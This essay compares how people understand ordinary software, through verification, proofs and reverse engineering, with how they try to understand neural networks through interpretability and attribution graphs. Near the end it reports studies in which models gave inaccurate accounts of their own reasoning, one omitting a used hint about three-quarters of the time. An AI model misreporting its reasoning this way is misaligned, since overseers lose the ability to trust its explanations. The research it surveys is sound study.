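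Defect density says more about exclusion. If a program has *d* defects per thousand lines, scattered independently, the chance that a stretch of *n* thousand lines has none is e^(−*dn*). With *d* = 0.6, a 20-line function has a 98.8 percent chance of being free of defects, and a 10,000-line module has a chance of 0.25 percent. Engineers can be right about nearly every function they read and still be wrong if they promise that the whole module never misbehaves. (For some programs they can replace the promise with a proof.)

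### Recognizing a bug requires an intention

Defects can also support the opposite conclusion, that people understand software quite well. When someone points out a bug, engineers can usually recognize it because they know what the code was supposed to do. OpenBSD's developers knew that a stranger should not be able to crash their machines, so they fixed the bug that allowed it. FFmpeg's developers fixed theirs too. Models could also find such mistakes, explain them and often suggest a repair, without help from the original programmers. This supports Welsh's claim that people can inspect and understand source code, at least one piece at a time, although no one pointed out the OpenBSD bug for 27 years.

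The developers' intentions aren't always so clear. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. After testing, Echo rated it low. Kim Herzig, Sascha Just and Andreas Zeller read more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects for "It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature" (2013) and found a similar problem. A third of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for a new feature or better documentation. The users who filed them had expected something the developers never promised.

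Because the AI searches concentrated on memory errors, they also make bugs look easier to recognize than they are. No program should write outside its own memory, so a reviewer can confirm such a bug without knowing the programmer's intentions. A reviewer would need to know those intentions to confirm a mistake in the €487 threshold.

In the delivery app, engineers can compare the refund rule with what the company wants and point to the line that has to change. People can recognize a language model's mistakes too, such as the answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, but engineers can't look for a weight that differs from what someone intended, because no one intended any weight to mean anything.

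## Proving that a program cannot do something

Knowing that a program can never misbehave in a certain way is the hardest kind of understanding to achieve, because tests alone can't establish it. Engineers use *formal verification* to do so. They write a specification in logic and a model that defines what each instruction of the program does. Then they prove that the program, as modelled, meets the specification, and software called a *proof checker* checks every step of the proof.

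### A proof about a loop

Suppose the delivery app accepts vouchers. All amounts are in whole cents.

```python
def apply_vouchers(price, vouchers):
    due = price
    for v in vouchers:
        if v <= due:
            due = due - v
    return due
```

The engineers want to prove that a customer never pays less than zero or more than the price. They need three statements:

- The *precondition*, which must hold at the start: the price and every voucher are at least 0.
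- The *loop invariant*, which must hold before and after every pass through the loop: 0 ≤ `due` ≤ `price`.
- The *postcondition*, which must hold at the end: the result is between 0 and `price`.

The proof goes like this:

1. Before the loop, `due` equals `price`, which is at least 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If a voucher is larger than `due`, nothing changes. Otherwise `due - v` is at least 0, and it is no larger than `due` because `v` isn't negative. The invariant still holds.
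3. The loop ends when the vouchers run out, and the function returns `due`. The invariant then gives the postcondition.

This covers every price and every list of vouchers. Testing just three vouchers, with every amount up to €1,000, would take about 10^20 runs.

The proof's usefulness also depends on its precondition and postcondition. A voucher of −500 cents would add €5 to the bill, so other code has to ensure that the precondition holds. The postcondition is weak, since a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Given a €10 order and vouchers for €6 and €5, the function uses only the first, and the proof doesn't show whether the company wants that.

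### Why Rice's theorem doesn't forbid such proofs

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever returns a negative number. Suppose one could, and take any program *P*. Write a new program that runs *P* and then returns −1. The new program returns a negative number exactly when *P* stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

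The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the one about vouchers. A verification tool may fail on some programs, and engineers can then supply an invariant or rewrite the code to make the proof easier. Even some short programs are hard to prove things about, such as one that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, but engineers rarely need such proofs.

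### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, an operating-system kernel that leaves jobs such as driving hardware to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into the proof specific to seL4.

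The specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The team proved that the C code *refines* the specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification allows. They did this in two steps, using a detailed design between the specification and the code. In the first step, about 80 percent of the effort went into invariants, such as the rule that every pointer in use leads to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, each of which must still hold after every kernel operation.

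The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. If those assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, enter an infinite loop or do anything the C standard leaves undefined, whatever other programs ask of it, even malicious ones. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the binary matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. The proof about the binary removes the need to trust the compiler and, according to the blog microkerneldude, the risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers interpret C differently.

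Students had already used the kernel in several projects, and other engineers had begun adapting it to another processor. That work had revealed 16 defects in the code, and verification then revealed another 144. In the intermediate design, which the team had tested fairly well, a surprisingly large share of the bugs were simple typos.

Changing a verified program means verifying it again, which can take a lot of work. Small optimizations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, but one large set of new features took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time the team had previously spent on verification. The Linux kernel is about 4,600 times as long as seL4. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, verifying Linux by hand would take about 50,000 person-years, and its developers would keep changing the code during that time.

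### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires, provided the source has no undefined behavior. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a proof language formerly called Coq. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

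In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested what this achieved. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and so have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the results. If one compiler's binary gave a different result from the others, they suspected a bug in that compiler.

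In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a function incorrectly, so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the *middle end*, which does much of the optimization. Csmith found none in CompCert's middle end after about six years of processor time. It did find six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end that made the compiler produce wrong code. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

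This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in how CompCert handles those.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and has a proof that its protocol, the rules by which the machines coordinate, works correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs:

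| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Protocol | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, so a request that arrived in two pieces could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Two bugs in IronFleet's tools could make an incorrect program pass verification.

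Three prototypes are too few to show how common such bugs are, but a recent example fits the pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, another language for programs and proofs. One theorem shows that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. For the post, Claude attacked the program with 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the program's archive reader, which had no proof.

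### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make verification much cheaper. A language model can write nonsense at no risk, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Within a year, AI systems were writing much longer proofs than people ever had:

| Program | Year | What the proof rules out | Lines of proof |
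|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2005 | Compiled code that departs from its source | 42,000, including the compiler |
| seL4 | 2009 | Behaviour the specification doesn't allow | 200,000 |
| 123 open-source libraries | October 2026 | Crashes and memory errors | 180 million |
| libsignal | November 2026 | Certain attacks on encrypted messages | 6.5 million |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work on the 123 libraries, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved properties of the compiled code, so the proofs don't depend on a compiler. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run code on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically turned these tests into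 specifications that rule out crashes on any input up to 64 MB, not just on the inputs tested. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

These results are still limited, and the programs are fairly small. OpenNET reports a typical size of 18,000 machine instructions, with about 600,000 lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points. They leave out problems with threads, dynamically loaded libraries and faulty hardware. Proving that a library never crashes also doesn't prove that its answers are correct.

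Libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, needed a more specific specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote that specification with human guidance, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Someone should read those lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

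People's work has therefore shifted towards specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI translated 1,276 textbook statements from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But the same definition of a correct translation worked for every statement, and most software has no such general definition. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the voucher example supports them. An AI could prove the postcondition in seconds without knowing which vouchers the company in that example wants to use first.

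Kleppmann was a little too confident about proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's checker. In August 2026, Lean's developers had to investigate soundness bugs, which can let a false proof through. They have since added other checkers. Claude wrote one under heavy expert supervision and proved that it accepts only consistent theories, provided that a standard set theory is consistent. The developers still recommend running several checkers, because the official checker checked that proof and a compiler bug could still cause errors. The risk is now small, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still advises people to run extra tests before they trust AI-generated Lean code.

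AI proofs also make exclusion possible without the other kinds of understanding. The people who verified seL4 had to work out why each invariant held, but an engineer who uses one of the 123 libraries can now know that certain inputs will never crash it, even though perhaps nobody knows why.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Most software still has no such proof, so engineers can rarely rule out a behaviour with certainty. But they can often state what they want to rule out. For example, "the app never keeps a tip after a cancellation" means that every refund for a cancelled order equals the price of the meal plus the tip, and the program has a variable for each of these amounts.

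Researchers can prove some things about trained networks too. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For a network *f* that labels images, an image *x* and a small number ε, the statement is

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*.

One way to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a neural network's label for it is to calculate with ranges. Suppose a unit in the network computes max(0, 2*a* − 3*b*), where *a* is between 1.0 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.2 and 0.3. Its output is then between 1.1 and 1.6. A program can compute such a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, the proof is complete. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the method often fails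 to prove that a large network is robust even when it is.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method on experimental networks, each with only 300 units, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. They also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete, so exact methods probably need exponential time in the worst case. Later tools handle larger networks, but no comparable proof seems to exist for a language model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

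A network of fixed size takes a limited number of steps to produce each word, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about it. Size is an obstacle, but AI might make it less of one, as it did for ordinary programs. However, nobody can yet state a claim such as "this model has no harmful goal" precisely enough to prove it. The robustness and aircraft properties each define a set of input numbers and a condition on the output numbers. Whether a paragraph of advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody can write that as a condition on words. Nobody knows which numbers inside a network, if any, amount to a goal. If interpretability researchers found out, a precise statement might become possible.

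A developer could instead try to prove that a second network, trained to detect harmful text, never flags the model's answers. That statement is precise, but it is only as good as the detector, which has no specification either. Ordinary software has similar gaps. Nobody can prove that the delivery app treats its drivers fairly, but its engineers can break fairness down into rules about tips and refunds and prove that the app follows some of them.

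Engineers can also prove things about the ordinary software around a neural network. The proof about `apply_vouchers` holds even if a language model chooses the vouchers, as long as the precondition is met, and seL4 enforces its access rules even if it is running a hostile AI. Such software can limit which files a model reads or how much money it refunds, but not what the model can persuade a customer to do.

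## Reading software without its source code, compared with reading a neural network

Claude could prove things about compiled libraries because every machine instruction has an exact meaning. People can read compiled code for the same reason, although it is much harder to follow than source code. *Reverse engineers* read it to study malware or to find vulnerabilities in programs whose makers keep the source secret. Reading car firmware this way has also exposed software that cheated in emissions tests. Olah compares interpretability to reverse engineering. If the comparison is right, people have already overcome an obstacle similar to a neural network's lack of readable source code.

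### What a compiler discards

Suppose the delivery app calculates its delivery fee with this C function:

```c
int delivery_fee(const struct order *o) {
    if (o->total >= 3000)     /* free from 30 euros */
        return 0;
    return 199 + 50 * o->km;
}
```

Here `o` points to the record of an order, with its total in cents and the distance in kilometres. A €20 order that travels 4 km costs €3.99 to deliver. A compiler might turn the function into these instructions, written in assembly language, the readable form of machine code:

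```
        xor   eax, eax
        cmp   dword ptr [rdi+4], 2999
        jg    done
        imul  eax, dword ptr [rdi+8], 50
        add   eax, 199
done:   ret
```

The first instruction sets the result, `eax`, to zero. The second compares 2,999 with the number stored four bytes into the record, and the third jumps to the end if the stored number is larger. Otherwise, the next two instructions multiply the number stored eight bytes in by 50 and add 199. The last one returns the result.

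The binary doesn't contain the names, the comment, or the information that the record describes an order, and it doesn't show which source file the function came from. Compilers often copy a function this short into the code that calls it, and then the function's boundary disappears too. This compiler also replaced "at least 3,000" with "more than 2,999". These are equivalent for whole numbers, so nobody can tell from the binary which one the programmer wrote.

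But the instructions are complete, and the processor's manual defines each of them. They even determine what happens if the multiplication overflows, which the C source leaves undefined. With these instructions, the result always wraps around.

A *decompiler* is a program that translates machine instructions back into something like C. It might produce this:

```c
int sub_401136(int *a1) {
    int result = 0;
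    if (a1[1] <= 2999)
        result = 50 * a1[2] + 199;
    return result;
}
```

The decompiler made up the function's name from its address in memory. An analyst then looks at the code that calls the function. It displays the result beside the word "Delivery", and displays `a1[2]` followed by "km". The analyst can now write a better version:

```c
/* Delivery fee in cents, called by the checkout page */
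int delivery_fee(struct order *order) {
    if (order->price > 2999)    /* free from 30 euros */
        return 0;
    return 199 + 50 * order->distance_km;
}
```

This is about as easy to read as the original. The name `price` may be slightly wrong if the total also includes a service charge, and the analyst would have to read the code that fills in the record to find out. The analyst can't learn from the binary why delivery is free for orders of €30 or more.

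### How reverse engineers work

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Each participant chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the steps while the interviewer watched and asked questions. Three used practice programs because their normal work was confidential. The original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

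The participants started with an overview to decide which parts to read. Fifteen listed the text stored in the program and its calls to outside libraries, which usually survive compilation. Seven ran the program. One of them saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version and searched the code for the pop-up's text, because the licence check was probably nearby.

They then scanned the most promising functions for familiar patterns. One analyst studying a botnet program saw the addresses of well-known websites, followed by library calls that open connections and a check of the result. He concluded that the program was testing whether it had internet access.

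Finally, they tested specific guesses by experiment. Thirteen ran the code under chosen conditions, mostly in a debugger, which can pause a program and show its memory. Five altered the binary to make it follow a certain path. One participant suspected that some malware used an encryption method called Blowfish, so he downloaded a public version and ran both on a file of zeros to compare the results. Such experiments raised new questions, and participants went back to scanning.

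The reverse engineers read code line by line only if it was simple or hard to run, and the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way. Fourteen of the engineers renamed variables as they worked out what each one was for. One said he could usually keep two operations in his head and wrote down anything longer.

Reverse engineers therefore understand the parts they need and leave most of a program unread, much as maintainers do with source code. Votipka and colleagues didn't measure whether the participants' conclusions were correct, and the participants may well have picked successes when asked for an interesting example.

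### What better decompilers and AI add

People can solve many more reverse-engineering tasks when a decompiler's output is readable. In a 2016 experiment, Khaled Yakdan and colleagues gave students and professional analysts six tasks based on real malware. Participants solved three times as many with DREAM++, a decompiler that produces simpler code and more meaningful names, as with the leading commercial decompiler. But the work was still slow. Votipka and colleagues report that people in that experiment took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines. In *RE-mind* (2022), 72 people, 33 of them experts, spent an average of nearly four hours each on two unfamiliar binaries.

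Language models can speed up this kind of analysis. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Zion Basque and colleagues had 24 novices and 24 experts analyse binaries with and without a model's help. With help, novices understood about twice as much and roughly matched the experts, although the model sometimes misled people with made-up details.

Models can also attempt *matching decompilation*, which means finding source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Fans did this by hand for all of the video game Super Mario 64. In late 2025, the programmer Chris Lewis had Claude work through the functions of another Nintendo game, Snowboard Kids 2, and reported more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. The task suits AI, as proofs do, because a computer can reject wrong attempts, in this case by comparing the bytes. The comparison can't check names, because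 a function compiles to the same bytes whether a variable is called `price` or `x`. Matching also requires the original compiler and settings.

### Olah's analogy

In 2022, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set out the comparison between the two fields in detail. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* even uses it to define the field. The main parallels are these:

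| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations |
| Memory | Activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A *neuron* is one of the units that make up a network, and its activation is a single number. A *feature* is harder to define, as Olah admits. Roughly, it is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture contains a car.

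Olah uses the analogy to answer the objection that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to study its behaviour case by case. `delivery_fee` also has too many inputs to study this way. It reads two 32-bit numbers, which have 2^64 possible combinations (about 18 billion billion), but six instructions describe what happens for all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, so people who learned to read them wouldn't need to go through the inputs.

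To read instructions, people have to know what the numbers in memory stand for. The line `a1[1] <= 2999` meant little until the analyst knew that `a1[1]` was a price. Olah therefore thinks the central task is to divide a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately, as reverse engineers divide memory into variables. He thinks this matters even more than dividing a network into modules, because a program written as one giant function might be hard to understand, but one whose memory didn't consist of coherent variables would be terrifying.

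Olah expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, but adds that people often eventually understand even a compiled operating system. That is true of any given part of the system but too optimistic about the whole, since nobody understands all of the Linux kernel even with its source code.

### Testing neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Reverse engineers know what sort of thing to look for, because people build programs out of loops, tables and checks. Interpretability researchers, like neuroscientists, often don't know. The two groups share some methods, such as disabling a part to see what stops working.

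Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. This 1975 chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

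First they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. When disabled, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Even a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was not specific to that game, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any game can use. The result depended on which operations each game needed while it started.

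The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

| Method | What it showed | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples had no direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
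| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers |
| Summarize all activity in six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

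Jonas and Kording could tell real findings from misleading ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. They could also see that none of the analyses revealed something electrical engineering students learn, that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Researchers who studied a brain in the same way could have published the brightness result as a discovery.

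They suggested that researchers use such chips to test new methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes one attempt, in which researchers trained an algorithm to recognize causes in one part of the 6502 and tested it on another.

### Objections to the chip study

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador says it expressed what most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. A computer's software is also separate from its hardware, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) also emphasizes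 this last difference and argues that many people were overselling the result.

The objection about software is strong, because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, not in the transistors. It also limits what the study shows about neural networks. In Olah's table, the chip corresponds to the network's architecture, which engineers already understand, and the program corresponds to its weights. So disabling a neuron is more like deleting lines from the game's program than breaking the processor.

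But disabling one part at a time can mislead people about networks too. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a very small network that had learned to play Space Invaders, scoring 337 points on average compared with 148 for random play. The network played about as well as before when they removed a certain neuron with all its connections, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

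They therefore also removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's *Shapley value*, its average contribution across those combinations. Suppose a system scores 100 if either of two parts works and 0 if neither does. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so both look useless. But if someone adds the parts in random order, each has an even chance of coming first and contributing all 100 points, so each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most important in the network, although a Shapley value doesn't show what a part does.

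Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods, but proposes using artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. Researchers studying a network can instead test a method by using it to form a hypothesis, predicting the result of a new experiment, and then running that experiment.

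A successful prediction is good evidence that an explanation is at least partly right, but it can't show how much the explanation leaves out. Jonas and Kording already knew how the microprocessor they studied worked, and the main thing they learned from this was how much their analyses had missed.

### How attribution graphs trace a model's answer

Interpretability researchers now follow roughly the procedure that Lindsay recommends. One of the most ambitious methods is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps by which a model reaches a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

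A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore work with features, in these steps:

1. They train a second network, called a *transcoder*, to imitate the parts of the model that process each word separately. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
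2. For one prompt, they swap the transcoder in for those parts. Its imitation isn't perfect, so they add whatever numbers are needed to correct it, which they call *error nodes*. They also copy the model's *attention*, which determines how information moves from one word to another.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. If a feature has activation *a* and the connection has strength *w*, it adds *a* × *w*.
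4. A program removes the least important parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which account for about 80 percent of the behaviour. That can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people group similar features by hand.
5. The researchers test the result by changing features in the original model.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention, which resembles a reverse engineer changing a value in a debugger, is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained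 a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

One large gap in the graphs concerns attention. They show what information moved between words, but not why it moved. For example, the researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph showed that the model picked answer B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right date.

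Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When a user wrote in scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, the model refused, but almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer a question because something switched off its tendency to say it doesn't know.

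Some of these gaps have narrowed. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers another version, developed at Fudan University, for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The figure of a quarter is from March 2025, so the share may be higher now.

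*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) gives more recent scores for transcoders. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to a graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that comes from features or words in the prompt rather than from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through no error nodes. On 100 prompts, the best transcoder scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for a more standard design. The replacement score is lower because errors add up along a path. If each step were 90 percent free of error, a five-step path would be only 59 percent free of error.

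These scores don't measure whether people understand the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues checked their own understanding of addition features, which they could test on every possible problem. They found they had made many mistakes when they named features from example texts alone. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it meant that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They expect to do worse with vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

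### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Olah's analogy holds best for the basic operations. Researchers know exactly what multiplication and addition do in a network, just as reverse engineers know what `add` does in a program. Both can pause what they are studying, read any number in it and change that number. They can also often ignore much of the computation. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a network, mostly in its early layers, is enough to reproduce the most likely next words.

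But a single instruction is much easier to interpret than a single weight. The instruction `add eax, 199` adds 199 wherever it occurs, and an analyst can guess from it that a basic fee is €1.99. An analyst can't make such a guess from a single weight, because its effect depends on thousands of others.

Identifying variables is a bigger problem in a neural network. In a conventional program, the processor reads four bytes at a particular address, so the binary shows where the price begins and ends. Two reverse engineers may give the price different names, but they won't disagree about how many numbers are in the record. In a network, a feature can be spread over many neurons, and the features that researchers find depend partly on their tools. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them, because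 the transcoder had divided "say *during*" into several narrower features. Larger transcoders tend to divide concepts even more finely.

Reverse engineers also know that someone wrote the program in a form people can read. They rarely recover the original text, but they can be confident that a reasonably short and orderly version exists. Nobody wrote a readable version of a neural network. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights, but accepts that a satisfying one may not exist for every network.

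The analogy is weakest when checking the answer. Someone who decompiles a function can compile the result and compare it with the original, byte by byte if they have the right compiler. The closest equivalent for a network is to run the transcoder version without error nodes. For a small test model, the best such version predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. Adding error nodes makes the match perfect, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input. It is like correcting a bad decompilation of `delivery_fee` by adding 37 cents because one particular order came out 37 cents too low. Even a perfect imitation could compute its answers differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to predict the effects of changing a feature, their predictions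 were reasonably accurate for the next few layers and much less accurate for distant ones.

Reverse engineers can read a whole function and establish what it never does, as long as they have found every instruction that can affect it. Interpretability researchers can explain some of a model's answers after the fact, but they can't establish what the model never does by reading it this way. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong with a model is only slight evidence that it is safe.

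## Authorship: reasons, records and purposes nobody declared

A reverse engineer can learn from the delivery app's binary that delivery is free for orders of €30 or more, but not why. When people say that code has an author, they may mean that someone had a reason for a line, that a record of the reason exists, or that someone who knows the reason is still around to ask. Any of these can be true of a line without the others, but people who contrast software with neural networks tend to assume that because somebody wrote the code, somebody knows the reason for it.

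Copied code was often written to meet the needs of a different program. Suppose a programmer at the delivery company needs the distance between a restaurant and a customer, and copies a function from an online forum. The function treats any distance under ten metres as zero, because the person who posted it was tracking parked cars and the GPS readings drifted. The programmer copied that rule only because the function worked. A comment linking to the forum would record where the function came from, but the person who posted it may not have logged in for ten years.

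People may not even know whether there was a reason for what old code does. The wholesaler's €487 threshold may come from a courier's contract or a typing mistake, but there is no record of its origin, and its author is gone.

Nobody had a reason for behaviour that arises from defaults. The person who wrote the delivery app's refund rule could explain the rule to an engineer who asked, but they never made a decision about tips.

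### Asking a model why it wrote something

Suppose an engineer asks a model to make the app retry failed payments. The model writes code that tries three times, waiting longer before each new attempt. The engineer didn't specify the number of attempts. The prompt records the request, and the full session, if the company keeps it, may also contain the model's remarks about the number.

If not, the engineer can still ask a model, which will readily explain that three attempts are a common compromise. But any competent reader of the code could have said the same, so the answer is weak evidence of why the model chose three. Even an immediate answer can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and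 carrying the 1. In another 2025 study at Anthropic, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

People also give wrong explanations of their own choices, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. But a human author can sometimes supply a fact that isn't in the code, such as the courier's contract, while a model that wrote "three" because programmers usually do has no such fact.

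Models make larger choices this way too. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that wrote no code by hand. In five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven and used the coding agent Codex to produce about a million lines, including tests and documentation. The engineers required Codex to check the form of any data entering the program, but didn't tell it how. Codex tended to use a library called Zod, and Lopopolo's only explanation is that the model seems to like it.

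### How much code AI writes, and how much of it people read

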